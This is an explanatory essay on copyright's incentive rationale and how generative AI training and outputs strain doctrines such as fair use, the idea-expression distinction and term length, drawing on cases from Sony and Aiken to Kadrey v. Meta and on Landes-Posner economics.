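# Copyright's purpose of encouraging creativity, and how generative AI strains the doctrines built on it

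## What copyright protects and how generative AI uses protected works

Copyright gives the author of a book, song, picture, film or computer program control over copying it for a limited time. Courts and legislatures justify that control mainly by the incentive argument: people create more works when they can control copying and so recover their costs. Generative AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, produce text, pictures, music or video on request. Developers build them by running enormous collections of human work, much of it still in copyright, through a statistical process called training. Madigan counted more than forty US lawsuits over this practice in *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, a 2025 memo supporting the copyright owners.

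### What an author owns

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* gives the owner the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it in public, and to authorize others to do so. Someone can infringe one of these rights without infringing the others. The House committee that reported the 1976 Copyright Act explained that a printer infringes by making copies he never sells, and a shop infringes by selling copies that somebody else printed. Adaptation covers translations, abridgments and film versions. A detailed commentary on a novel, or a piece of music inspired by it, would not normally infringe, because neither takes any portion of the book.

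A work qualifies for copyright under the U.S. Code if it is original and its author has fixed it in some lasting form. An original work need not be novel, ingenious or aesthetically good. A clumsy poem written on a napkin qualifies, but the same poem improvised aloud and never recorded gets no federal protection.

Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds of a work. It leaves ideas, facts and methods free to use, a division lawyers call the idea–expression distinction. For example, *The Wide Window*, a children's novel published in 2000 under the name Lemony Snicket, is about three orphans and a villain who is after their inheritance. Anyone may write a story about orphans and a greedy villain, but reprinting Snicket's sentences requires permission. Changing a few of those sentences doesn't necessarily avoid infringement, since the committee wrote that even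 wide departures from the original infringe if they take the author's expression. US courts call the threshold for infringement substantial similarity.

Copyright also expires. For works created since 1978, the U.S. Code sets the term at the author's life plus 70 years. Works made for hire, such as those employees write on the job, are protected for 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. The same term applies to a pseudonymous book unless the copyright records reveal who wrote it. Under either rule, the copyright in *The Wide Window* lasts into the 2090s. Under the older system, a copyright lasted 28 years and the owner could renew it once, for 56 years in all. Authors complained that their early books were entering the public domain within their lifetimes and competing with their new ones, and Congress extended the term to life plus 50 in 1976, then to life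 plus 70 in 1998. The committee knew that owners let about 85 percent of copyrights lapse without renewing them.

Fair use is the main US defence to a claim of infringement. It excuses some unlicensed copying, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. No fixed percentage or number of words is safe, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use*, a guide from the federal agency that registers copyrights. Judges weigh four factors case by case:

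1. Purpose and character of the use: the rap group 2 Live Crew could borrow from a Roy Orbison song in order to parody it, because parody is a transformative use, one that adds a new purpose or character and does not merely replace the original.
2. Nature of the work: copying from a novel is harder to excuse than copying from a news item.
3. Amount taken: a reviewer who quotes two lines of a thriller is on safer ground than one who prints the page that reveals the murderer.
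4. Effect on the market: a photocopied textbook counts heavily against the copier if students use it instead of buying the book.

### One novel, three stages

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, split the making and use of a generative system into eight stages. They argue that nobody can analyse one stage alone, since whether an output is fair use, for instance, can depend on how the developer assembled the training data. For most legal purposes, the eight stages reduce to acquiring works, training on them, and producing outputs. *The Wide Window* is the example again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes a line from it to explain how training works, and the rest of the example is hypothetical.

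The developer first needs a copy. It could buy the book and scan it, or pay for a licence. Microsoft, for example, agreed to pay the publisher HarperCollins $5,000 for each title whose author consents, with half going to the author. Many developers have instead downloaded what they wanted. Most of the text comes from web scraping, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Whole books are scarcer online, so some developers have taken them from pirate collections known as shadow libraries. The Pile, a collection that several developers used for training, drew on 22 sources, including Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing site. Developers often describe such material as "publicly available", which may mean only that it is on the internet.

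The developer then prepares the collected material. Software strips out menus and "like" counters, and sometimes the author's name and the copyright notice. It may delete duplicates or deliberately repeat material from sources the developer values. By this point, the developer may have several complete copies of *The Wide Window* on its machines. These are training copies, which are copies made to train a model. Making them clearly falls within the right to reproduce, so the dispute is over whether fair use excuses them. The source of the copies may affect the answer. According to Copyright Corner's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026), the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* excused training on lawfully acquired books but refused, at that stage, to excuse a central library of pirated ones.

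Training begins with tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The Copyright Office quotes a line from a novel, "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book". Given the tokens for "There are few", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really follows, "sights", and shifts the weights slightly to make "sights" more likely. It then does the same for "sadder" and each later token in the text. A sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* also opens with "There are few", but continues with "people", so training on it shifts the weights to make "people" more likely. After billions of these adjustments, the model's probabilities generally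 reflect which tokens tend to follow others.

The chance that a model will reproduce a passage of n tokens, once it has the first, is the product of the chances at each step:

P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

For an ordinary passage that appeared once in the training data, many of these factors are small and the product is close to zero. When they are all large, the model has memorized the passage, meaning that it retains the text closely enough for someone to extract it. One test on Meta's Llama 3 model used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky devised to be grammatical nonsense and that nobody could guess from general knowledge of English. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent, and it gave each later word more than 90 percent. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the model about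 a one in seven chance, or better, of producing the whole sentence from its first word.

Commenters to the U.S. Copyright Office disagreed sharply about how much models memorize. Google maintained that a model contains no copy of its training data. OpenAI described the weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships, and called verbatim output "a bug, not a feature". News publishers answered that a model that can recite an article still contains it, whatever the mechanism. The most sensible account seems to be Cooper and Grimmelmann's, in a separate article that the Office cites. They argue that the patterns in a model can be very abstract or very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized text. Google's position looks too strong in light of the Chomsky test, but that test used a famous sentence that appears in many places, so it is poor evidence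 that a model holds a whole children's novel. Memorization is more likely with duplicates in the data, larger models, and repeated training on the same example. Meta pointed to research that put the rate for one model at around one percent. That model trained on the Pile, which has more than 200 million documents, so even one percent is a good deal of text.

The last stage is output, which may or may not reproduce parts of the novel. If a user asks for a scene about orphans beside a lake and the model returns a page of *The Wide Window* nearly word for word, it has reproduced expression, but a new scene that shares at most a gloomy narrator with Snicket's book uses only ideas and style, which copyright leaves free. Harder cases fall in between, such as a girl who ties up her hair with a ribbon whenever she has to invent something, as Snicket's heroine does. Law professor Matthew Sag calls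 this the Snoopy problem: the more abstractly the law protects a work, as it does with a cartoon character, the more likely a model is to "copy" it.

A model's output depends on more than its training. Most people use a model through a product, and the company that built the product chooses what goes into the model and what reaches the user. Many products search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A chapter of the novel could reach a user this way even if the model had never trained on it. Companies also add filters that block certain requests or catch long verbatim passages before the user sees them. The same model could reproduce a page in one product but not in another. In their suit against Anthropic, music publishers listed 500 instances in which a plain request for a song's lyrics returned a nearly identical copy.

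An author can object to the copying of a novel for AI training even if no output resembles the novel. The author can also object to market dilution, the loss of sales to AI works that compete with human works without copying their expression. Traditional infringement law does little to address market dilution because it starts from the copying of protected expression.

### A test for each rule

A copyright rule can stay word for word the same while the facts that made it useful change. Three questions bring this out:

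- What job does the rule do for copyright's purpose?
- What does it assume about the cost, speed and authorship of creative work?
- Does generative AI break that assumption?

The incentive argument for copyright depends on copying being much easier than writing. Writing a novel takes a year or more, and copying it takes almost nothing. Speed matters to the idea–expression distinction because a rival may use Snicket's premise for free but has to write a different book, and the months this takes give the first author some protection from competition. Authorship matters because an incentive works only on someone who can respond to it, and the law has generally assumed that a person creates each new work.

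The third question needs care because new technology nearly always changes some fact in the background of a rule, and the rule may still work. The answer depends on whether the rule relied on that fact.

### The test on a video recorder

A dispute over home taping illustrates this without involving AI. In 1976, Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a machine that let people record television programmes at home. They did not pursue any viewers. They argued that viewers infringed copyright by taping and that Sony was liable for selling them the means. The trial court ruled for Sony, an appeals court reversed, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

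The case concerned the exclusive right to copy, which was meant to let the studios earn enough from their programmes to keep making them. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority, "The purpose of copyright is to create incentives for creative effort". He reasoned that a copy with no demonstrable effect on the market does not weaken that incentive, and that banning it would merely keep people from seeing the work.

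The right to copy encourages creativity on the assumption that an unauthorized copy costs the owner something, usually a sale. The Betamax lowered the cost of copying, since any household that owned one could record a whole film on a reusable tape. It was less clear that the studios lost money, because they earned their fees from broadcasts that viewers watched free and advertisers paid for. According to Harvard's *Sony Corp. v. Universal Studios*, a summary of the case, the studios feared that viewers would fast-forward through the advertisements, advertisers would then pay the networks less, and the networks would pay the studios less.

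The evidence did not support this. Surveys from 1978 showed that most owners taped programmes to watch once at a later time and then erased them, a practice known as time-shifting. In Sony's survey, more than 80 percent watched at least as much regular television as before. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far, and the trial judge found their forecasts of future harm speculative. So the machine had changed the cost of copying but had not reduced the studios' income, and the Court held that private time-shifting was fair use. It also held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sports leagues, religious broadcasters and the makers of some educational programmes did not object to taping.

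The answer depended heavily on the burden of proof. For noncommercial copying, the majority required the owner to show some meaningful likelihood of harm. For commercial copying it presumed harm, though the Court cut back that presumption in 1994. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, saw fair use as a kind of subsidy from the first author that lets a second, such as a scholar who quotes, add something that benefits the public. On his view, viewers who tape a whole film have no claim to fair use because they add nothing, and the studios' thin evidence matters much less.

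The majority also thought Congress was better placed to rewrite copyright for a major new technology, and said it could take "a fresh look" if it chose. The outcome might have been different on other facts. Both sides' surveys found that a substantial number of owners were building libraries of tapes, and a household that has recorded a film has less reason to buy it.

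## Deciding what copyright is for

In the Betamax case, Justice Stevens described copyright's purpose as creating incentives for creative effort. Judges and legislators have also said it exists to spread knowledge, pay authors fairly for their labour, and respect the bond between an author and a work. For most of copyright's history, it rarely mattered which purpose a court preferred, because only a person could write the novel the public wanted, and paying her served most of these purposes at once. James Madison relied on this overlap in *Federalist* No. 43 in 1788, when he wrote that, for copyrights and patents alike, the public good "fully coincides" with the claims of individuals.

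Generative AI can benefit readers at authors' expense. If a model writes spy novels that readers like well enough, readers gain cheap books and spy novelists lose income. Whether that is a success or a failure for copyright depends on what one thinks copyright is for.

### The encouragement of learning

The British Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, usually called the first modern copyright law, in 1710. Its full title begins "An Act for the Encouragement of Learning". Until a few years earlier, a guild of London booksellers and printers, the Stationers' Company, had dominated the trade and helped the Crown censor it. The law gave the author of a new book exclusive printing rights for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive at the end of the first term.

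Parliament had several aims in the Statute of Anne. In the preamble it complained that unauthorized reprinting was ruining authors, booksellers and their families, and it wanted to encourage "Learned Men to Compose and Write useful Books". It also made publishers supply copies to nine libraries, and it let anyone who thought a book too expensive complain to officials who could lower the price. The statute therefore offers support for the views that copyright exists to pay authors, to encourage new books, or to keep knowledge affordable.

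The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, gives Congress the power to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by granting authors and inventors exclusive rights in their writings and discoveries for limited times. In an article listed in *Related Citations*, Georgetown Law's bibliography of scholarship on the clause, Pamela Samuelson reads the clause as endorsing Parliament's break with the old booksellers' system. The first US copyright act, passed in 1790, borrowed the British phrase "for the encouragement of learning".

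### What "Science" and "Progress" meant in 1787

In the 1780s "science" covered much more than physics and chemistry. Olson (2011) defines it as knowledge and the liberal arts in general, and Justice Breyer (2012), dissenting in *Golan v. Holder*, defined it as "learning" or "knowledge". Neither side in that case disputed the broad meaning. The founders meant copyright to promote science and patents to promote the useful arts, roughly what people now call technology. A modern reader would naturally reverse the two, connecting copyright with the "Arts" in the clause and patents with the "Science".

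Some scholars think "science" meant something narrower than knowledge in general. According to Georgetown Law's summaries, Ned Snow takes it to mean a system of knowledge made up of distinct branches of study, and Lawrence Solum takes it to mean systematic learning of enduring value. Applied strictly, either definition would make it hard to explain why copyright covers a formulaic romance novel. Congress has never limited copyright this way, and the 1790 act covered maps, charts and books with no requirement that they be learned.

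The meaning of "progress" is more contested. Most people take it to mean improvement. In *What is Congress Supposed to Promote?*, the legal scholar Malla Pollack (2002) compared four possible meanings: better knowledge, a larger number of works, works of greater economic value, and the spread of knowledge to the population. After reviewing dictionaries, the *Pennsylvania Gazette* and writing on the idea of progress, she found the strongest evidence for "spread". She argued that a court that accepted this meaning would require Congress to put public access to works ahead of their mere existence, and would strike down the 1998 extension of copyright terms.

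Olson found that the word could also mean an advance in knowledge, and so reads the clause as covering both the creation and the spread of learning. This seems the safest reading, and even Pollack puts improvement and spread at two ends of a continuum, since somebody has to write a book before anybody can circulate it. The historical record can't settle much more. The delegates in Philadelphia approved the clause unanimously and left no account of a debate about it, and the historian Edward Walterscheid, also in Georgetown's list, thinks people who look for its origins are largely guessing.

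Pollack wanted the idea of spread to restrain Congress, but the Supreme Court used it to give Congress more room. In 1994 Congress gave copyright to many foreign works that Americans had been free to use, in order to comply with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Conductors, performers and others who had relied on those works sued. They argued that the law could not promote progress because the works already existed, so it gave nobody a reason to create one. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that incentives for new works are "an essential means" of spreading knowledge but not the only one. Part of her evidence was that until 1976 an author generally got federal copyright by publishing, so for nearly two centuries the law had rewarded dissemination more directly than writing. The Court, which had already upheld the 1998 extension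 in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), left Congress to judge which copyright system, taken as a whole, serves the clause.

A judge today is therefore very unlikely to strike down a copyright statute for failing to encourage creativity. Copyright's purpose matters more when a judge applies an old statute to a new technology or weighs the fair use factors.

### A radio and a telephone directory

The leading statement on copyright's purpose and new technology comes from a lawsuit over a radio in a chicken restaurant. George Aiken played the radio through four ceiling speakers in his Pittsburgh fast-food shop. In March 1972 a local station broadcast two copyrighted songs while customers were eating, and the songs' owners sued him because he, unlike the station, had no licence. In 1909, before commercial radio existed, Congress had given copyright owners the exclusive right to perform a song publicly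 for profit, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether switching on a radio was a performance.

In *Twentieth Century Music Corp. v. Aiken* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that George Aiken did not "perform" songs under copyright law by playing the radio in his restaurant. The station had already paid for the broadcast, and ruling against Aiken would have let copyright owners sell licences to every car wash and dentist's office with a radio, for what was basically one performance. Justice Stewart wrote that copyright's immediate effect is a fair return for the author's labour, but its ultimate aim is to use that incentive "to stimulate artistic creativity for the general public good". He concluded that when new technology makes the statute's words ambiguous, courts should read them in light of that aim.

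In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court held that labour without creativity is not enough for copyright protection. Feist, a directory publisher, had copied more than a thousand listings from the customer directory of Rural, a Kansas telephone company. Some lower courts had protected such compilations because of the effort behind them, a theory known as "sweat of the brow". Justice O'Connor rejected the theory, writing that the primary objective of copyright "is not to reward the labor of authors" but to promote progress. The Court found that Rural's alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers was not original enough to qualify.

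In both cases the justices treated paying authors as a means of benefiting the public. They had no reason to consider what should happen if the public could benefit without authors being paid.

### Two recent appeals to the same purpose

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered copyright's purpose in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books it took from shadow libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced no evidence that the models would dilute the market for their books. But he opened with a principle that favours authors, writing that copyright law is above all about "preserving the incentive for human beings to create artistic and scientific works".

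He thought a flood of machine-written biographies would probably not hurt Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, because so many people already want to read it. But it could hurt lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, and then fewer people would write them. He expected the same for the typical romance or spy novel. He was less sure about memoirs, since people read them because of who wrote them.

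Four pages later, Chhabria described copyright's goal differently. Citing *Aiken*, he described it as "broad public availability of literature, music, and the other arts", with authors' exclusive rights as a means to it. The two statements are consistent for ordinary piracy, because a pirated biography takes income from the biographer and so discourages the writing of more biographies. They are harder to reconcile if a model can produce those biographies, and Chhabria did not explain why human incentives should still come first in that case.

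One possible explanation is that the public needs human authors for things that models can't get from existing books. A biographer who interviews Johnson's former aides adds facts to the world, and a model trained on her book can only repackage them. If biographers stop doing this, readers eventually lose too. The argument is good for biography and journalism but weaker for the formulaic spy novel, which Chhabria thought especially exposed. Defending the spy novelist requires claiming that human creation matters for its own sake or that readers would miss the variety, and neither claim obviously follows from *Aiken*. The U.S. Copyright Office takes a position close to Chhabria's. In a 2025 report, quoted in *What Qualifies as Creativity*, an article on authorship and generative AI, it described incentives for human authors as "the means to promote progress".

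The Trump administration starts from the same clause and reaches the opposite result. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the litigation that the *New York Times*, book authors and others have brought against OpenAI. The government is not a party to the litigation but filed the brief to give its view, arguing that making developers pay to train on text would severely hamper "the Progress of Science and useful Arts".

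The department argues that the copyright clause, *Feist* and *Aiken* make the public the main beneficiary of copyright. On its account, authors need some financial incentive, but total control over copying would shrink public knowledge, which is why courts have always allowed some unlicensed use. Training produces a tool that helps people write stories, compose songs and do research. The department cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and notes that writers at the *Times* use such tools to plan and edit articles. It argues that requiring developers to buy licences would therefore reduce the creativity that copyright is meant to encourage. The requirement might also leave the field to the few technology companies that could afford the fees, with the money going disproportionately to old media companies with large archives. The department concludes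 that copyright is "not just (or even primarily) about protecting financial incentives for original authorship".

The most persuasive part of this argument is that people create things with AI. If copyright exists to encourage human beings to create, then a songwriter who works with a model counts too, and a judge who looks only at lost sales ignores what people create with AI. Chhabria's opening gives little weight to those users.

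The department's use of *Aiken* is less convincing. The department quotes Stewart on the fair return to authors and on the general benefits to the public, but omits the sentence between them, which says that the ultimate aim is to stimulate artistic creativity and that the author's fair return is the incentive. The public is still the beneficiary in the full passage, but the Court expected it to benefit through paying authors. The department also opens its brief with American dominance in AI and national security. Those are real government interests, but they are not the Constitution's reason for copyright. The department's reading also does not bind the court. The department argues that the Copyright Office's contrary view on market dilution deserves no deference, and the same reasoning applies to the department's own view.

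The two sides also disagree about how a duty to pay would affect AI development. The department thinks it would at least hamper American developers. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would stop the technology, reasoning that companies that expect to earn billions or trillions of dollars from it will find a way to pay if they really need the books. If he is right, the public could have the tools and authors could be paid, so the two readings would conflict much less.

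### Whether technological progress counts equally

The department draws on Edward Lee, a law professor who follows AI litigation on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lee argues that technological progress matters as much to copyright as creative progress does. Because the Constitution's phrase is "Science and useful Arts", he thinks courts weighing fair use should count a new technology as a public benefit, as they would new books and songs. He relies heavily on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google made fair use of part of the Java programming platform when it copied it to build its phone software, Android. The Court described the copying as consistent with the creative "progress" that is copyright's basic constitutional objective. Lee also stresses that university researchers were training models on large datasets before companies were, and that the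 United States is competing with China.

The constitutional text is a problem for Lee's reading. As Ginsburg explained in *Golan*, Congress's copyright power relates to the progress of science, and its patent power to the progress of the useful arts. On that division, encouraging someone to invent a better way to train models is a job for patent law, and the useful arts are not a reason to cut back an author's copyright. Lee can reply that the Court is inconsistent about this. O'Connor quoted the whole phrase in *Feist*, where only copyright was at issue, and the justices in *Google v. Oracle* praised a technology in a copyright case. But Google had copied computer code, and the progress that impressed the Court was largely that programmers could use their existing skills to write new programs, which copyright also protects. The case supports counting a technology that helps people create,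 but it doesn't establish that technology counts equally.

There is also no obvious way to measure the two kinds of progress against each other. Suppose unlicensed training speeds up drug discovery and halves the number of people who can make a living writing novels. A judge who gives the two "equal" weight still has no common unit for them, and the benefits of a sufficiently useful machine would nearly always outweigh the harm to writing. Lee could avoid most of these difficulties by dropping the useful arts and relying on "Science". If that word meant knowledge, and if *Golan* is right that spreading knowledge is a proper aim, a chatbot that explains tax law or chemistry to millions of people promotes the kind of progress copyright is meant to promote. That argument needs evidence that the chatbot is accurate and that the people who produce the knowledge will keep publishing it.

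Lee has a narrower argument that seems stronger. In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New Paper* (2026), which announces an article the department cites, Lee contends that recognizing market dilution as a form of harm would violate both the copyright clause and the First Amendment. The clause lets Congress give authors rights in "their respective Writings", and a new romance novel that takes no expression from an older one is not the older author's writing. Chhabria's supporters can answer that the older author is suing over copies of her own book made for training, and that the competing novels only help to measure the harm from that copying. This answers only part of Lee's objection, because what the older author can prevent or charge for would still depend on competition from books that took nothing she owns.

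### What the author is owed

All of these arguments judge copyright by its results. Other justifications begin with the author and would hold even if copyright encouraged no new work.

One possible purpose of copyright is a fair return for labour. In a footnote to *Aiken*, Stewart quoted Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, who warned against depriving able people of "the reward of their ingenuity and labour" or the world of improvements. This reflects the view, associated with John Locke, that people have a natural right to what they make by their own work. Scholars dispute whether the founders shared it. In Georgetown Law's list, Adam Mossoff argues that early Americans defined patent rights partly in those terms, while Walterscheid argues that the constitutional clause lets Congress create rights but does not recognise any that authors already had. The Supreme Court took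 a similar view to Walterscheid's in 1834, when it held in *Wheaton v. Peters* that common-law protection ended once an author published. After *Wheaton* and *Feist*, labour alone carries little weight in US law, though the idea of a fair return still influences what judges write.

The other justification is the author's personal tie to the work. On this view a novel expresses its author's personality, so misusing it wrongs the author even if the author loses no money. *What Qualifies as Creativity* follows the scholar Mark Rose in tracing copyright's rise alongside the Romantic idea of the author as a lone genius. Earlier writers more often saw themselves as working within a tradition, as Shakespeare did when he reworked older versions of the Lear story. Continental European countries built this personal tie into their law as moral rights, which include the right to be named as author and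 to object to distortion of the work. In France these rights last forever and authors cannot sell them. After the American director John Huston died, his children sued in France to stop a television channel from showing a colourized version of *The Asphalt Jungle*. They won, even though the US company that owned the film had approved the colouring.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive, which brought member states' rules on copying closer together, mixes this tradition with economics. In the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start, EU legislators called for a high level of protection because copyright is "crucial to intellectual creation". They also wrote that authors must receive "an appropriate reward" for the use of their work, and that strong protection safeguards artists' "independence and dignity". The directive leaves moral rights themselves to national law. The EU test for protection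 is also personal, since a work must be "its author's own intellectual creation". The contrast with the United States is easy to exaggerate. Breyer wrote in dissent in *Golan* that America's utilitarian view of copyright sets it apart from continental Europe, but the majority rejected the idea that this prevents Congress from bringing the two systems closer.

The two justifications lead to different complaints about AI. A reasonable fee would satisfy a writer who thinks of copyright in terms of labour, but one who thinks of it in terms of personality may want to refuse at any price. A licence like HarperCollins's, which requires the author's consent and pays a fee, would answer both. But moral rights fit training awkwardly, because they protect a particular work from distortion and training on a novel does not alter the novel. The stronger case is against a model's output, for instance when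 a chatbot attributes to a novelist a passage she never wrote.

### Four readings applied to one biography

Suppose a scholar writes a lesser-known biography of Lyndon Johnson. A developer trains a model on it without asking, and readers then turn to free AI-written biographies that copy none of its sentences. The harm is different under each reading of copyright's purpose.

| Reading | Main support | What counts as harm from AI | The Johnson biographer |
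|---|---|---|---|
| More works for the public | *Aiken*'s "general public good"; *Feist* | Readers end up with fewer, worse or less varied works | Harm only if the free biographies are poorer, or if nobody does the research for the next one |
| Incentives for human authors | Chhabria's opening in *Kadrey*; the Copyright Office | People expect to earn less from new work and so create less | Harm as soon as falling sales discourage writers like her, even if readers are content |
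| Spread of knowledge and technology | Pollack and *Golan* on spread; Lee on technology | Knowledge reaches fewer people, for instance because unreliable text crowds out sound work or authors stop publishing openly | Probably no harm, if the free biographies are accurate, because more people learn about Johnson |
| The author's due | Lord Mansfield; moral rights; the 2001 directive's "appropriate reward" | Someone uses a work without payment or consent, distorts it, or gives the wrong person credit | Harm when the developer copies her book, before she loses a single sale |

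## Testing whether copyright's rules encourage creative work

Judges often say that copyright encourages creativity, but they rarely ask how much a particular rule encourages it. Economists have tried to work that out. The standard model comes from *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (1989), in which the economist William Landes and the federal appeals judge Richard Posner asked how far economic efficiency could explain the rules that judges and legislators had adopted.

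### The first copy and the next one

A book has two kinds of cost. The author's time, the editing and the typesetting cost the same whether the book sells ten copies or a million. Landes and Posner call this the cost of expression. Printing and distribution add a cost for every copy. Anyone who reprints a finished book pays for printing and distribution but almost nothing for expression.

A novel might cost $40,000 to write and edit. If each copy costs $5 to print and ship and sells for $15, the publisher makes $10 a copy and needs 4,000 sales to break even. If anyone may reprint the novel, a rival who also spends $5 a copy can charge $14, another can charge $13, and competition pushes the price down towards $5. At $5 the margin is zero, and no number of sales will recover the $40,000. A publisher who expects this will turn the novel down, and readers who would have paid $15 for it never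 get to read it.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose half of all novels sell 1,000 copies, the other half sell 7,000, and nobody can tell in advance which will do well. The average is 4,000, so a publisher that puts out many novels breaks even. But a copier can wait and reprint only the hits. If copiers take half the sales of each hit, the publisher's average drops to 2,250 and it loses money.

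Protection also has drawbacks. A reader who would pay $8 for the novel goes without it at $15, although another copy would cost only $5 to make. Landes and Posner call the balance between access and incentives the central problem in copyright law. They also stress that copyright makes later works more expensive to create, a point they thought other scholars had neglected. New novels borrow characters, situations and plot details from old ones, and the more of these the law protects, the more a novelist must pay for, disguise or avoid.

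In their notation e(z) is the cost of expression when copyright has strength z. Put simply, an author will write a book if

expected sales × (price − cost per copy) ≥ e(z)

Stronger copyright raises the left side by keeping copiers out, but it also raises the right side. Suppose a stricter law removes some close imitations and lifts the margin on the novel from $10 to $11, but the novelist must now spend $8,000 on licences and legal advice to use a plot device that used to be free. The novel now costs $48,000 and needs about 4,360 sales to cover that, up from 4,000, so the stricter law has made it harder to pay for.

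In Landes and Posner's model, authors borrow from earlier authors and lend to later ones, so as a group they should want copyright to be neither too weak nor too strong. The first generation is the exception because it has nobody to borrow from. The model also treats the author and the publisher as one person, so it doesn't show how much of the $10 reaches the novelist.

### How the model explains the doctrines

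The example justifies the exclusive right to copy, which stops rivals from pushing the price down to $5. The model also explains why the right covers only copying. A patent owner can sue someone who came up with the same invention independently, but a novelist can't sue someone who happened to write the same paragraph. Landes and Posner point out that inventors can search existing patents, but no author could check billions of pages of old books to avoid a coincidence. They add that a writer who arrives at the same paragraph alone has done all the work of writing it and taken nothing from anybody. Courts are stricter about popular songs, where even unconscious copying infringes, because simple melodies are few and a songwriter has probably heard the hits on the radio.

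Copyright leaves ideas free for a similar reason. Suppose a hundred novelists each want to write about young lovers from feuding families. If the first could own that premise, the other 99 would have to find a different one, hide the resemblance or buy a licence, and some of them would give up. The first novelist would be rewarded for almost no effort, since the premise is centuries old. Landes and Posner think that authors who did not know which of them would have an idea first would nearly all vote to protect only expression. They also expect that ownership of ideas would set off a rush to claim premises, not to write about them but to charge authors who wanted to use them.

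This is persuasive for fiction but less so for their other example, the Coase theorem, a famous result in economics about how people bargain over legal rights. Ronald Coase needed years of education and thought to reach it. Landes and Posner answer that a major theorist is rewarded in other ways, such as reputation and salary, and that courts would struggle to decide which articles used the theorem. They are probably right, but that means the incentive comes from universities, not copyright.

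They see fair use as another way to lower the cost of later works. The best-known economic account of it is Wendy Gordon's, which the law professor published in 1982 while the Betamax case was still before the courts. Gordon starts from the assumption that people who want to use a work should normally buy permission. Sometimes the market for permission fails. A reviewer might pay $5 to quote two paragraphs, and the publisher might accept $1, but if finding the right person and agreeing terms takes $50 worth of time, there will be no deal even though both would gain. In other cases the owner would refuse at any reasonable price, as a novelist might refuse a parodist. Gordon would excuse a use when three conditions hold:

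- the market for permission has failed
- society is better off if the use goes ahead
- excusing it would not substantially harm the owner's incentive to create

Technology can change whether Gordon's first condition is met. If an online agency can sell a licence in seconds, the reviewer's $50 problem disappears, along with that reason for fair use. Gordon later stressed that the parodist's case is different, because cheap licensing doesn't help when the owner wants to suppress criticism. For AI training, the cost of bargaining better justifies copying billions of web pages with unknown owners than copying books from a publisher like HarperCollins, which already sells licences.

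### Twenty more years

People argued about how long copyright should last well before economists had models of it. In 1841 the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay spoke in the House of Commons against a bill to extend copyright to sixty years after the author's death. He agreed that authors had to be paid and thought a monopoly the least objectionable way to do it. But he called copyright "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers", and he wanted the tax to last no longer than its purpose required. Samuel Johnson had died 56 years earlier, and under the bill some bookseller would still have owned the copyright in his works. Macaulay asked whether knowing this would have made Johnson work any harder.

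The U.S. Supreme Court heard a more mathematical version of the argument in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). Eric Eldred, who published old books free online, challenged the 1998 act that added 20 years to copyright. The term rose from 75 to 95 years for works made for hire and for older works still under copyright. Seventeen economists, including Kenneth Arrow, Milton Friedman and Ronald Coase, filed a brief supporting Eldred.

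Their point was that money in the distant future is worth very little now. At 7 percent interest, a dollar due in 75 years is worth less than a cent today, because less than a cent in the bank would grow into a dollar by then. The value today of $1 a year for n years is

(1 − 1.07⁻ⁿ) / 0.07

This comes to about $14.20 for 75 years and $14.26 for 95. A perpetual copyright would be worth $14.29, so the 75-year term already gave authors nearly all of that value. The extra 20 years add less than seven cents, or about half a percent. If the publisher of the $40,000 novel sold the same number of copies every year, it would need to sell about 282 a year to recover its costs over 75 years, and one or two fewer over 95.

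A discount rate of 7 percent may be too high. At 3 percent, the extension adds about 5.5 percent, which is enough to matter to some people. But assuming steady sales greatly overstates the extension's value, since most books stop selling within a few years. Justice Breyer's dissent cited an estimate that only about 2 percent of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old still had commercial value.

The Court upheld the act by seven votes to two. Justice Ginsburg questioned the importance of the arithmetic more than its accuracy. She noted that musicians such as Bob Dylan and Quincy Jones had told Congress that providing for their heirs was an incentive to create. She also accepted that Congress could want to give American authors the same term as Europeans and to encourage owners to restore and distribute old works. These last two aims are reasonable, but they have little to do with getting new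 books written. The act also extended the copyrights of people who were already dead. Ginsburg answered that Congress had always applied longer terms to existing works, so authors could count on it. She described the history fairly, but any later extension is worth even less to a living author than the one in the statute, because it is less certain.

Landes and Posner later proposed shorter terms that owners could renew indefinitely for a fee. They expected most owners to let worthless copyrights lapse.

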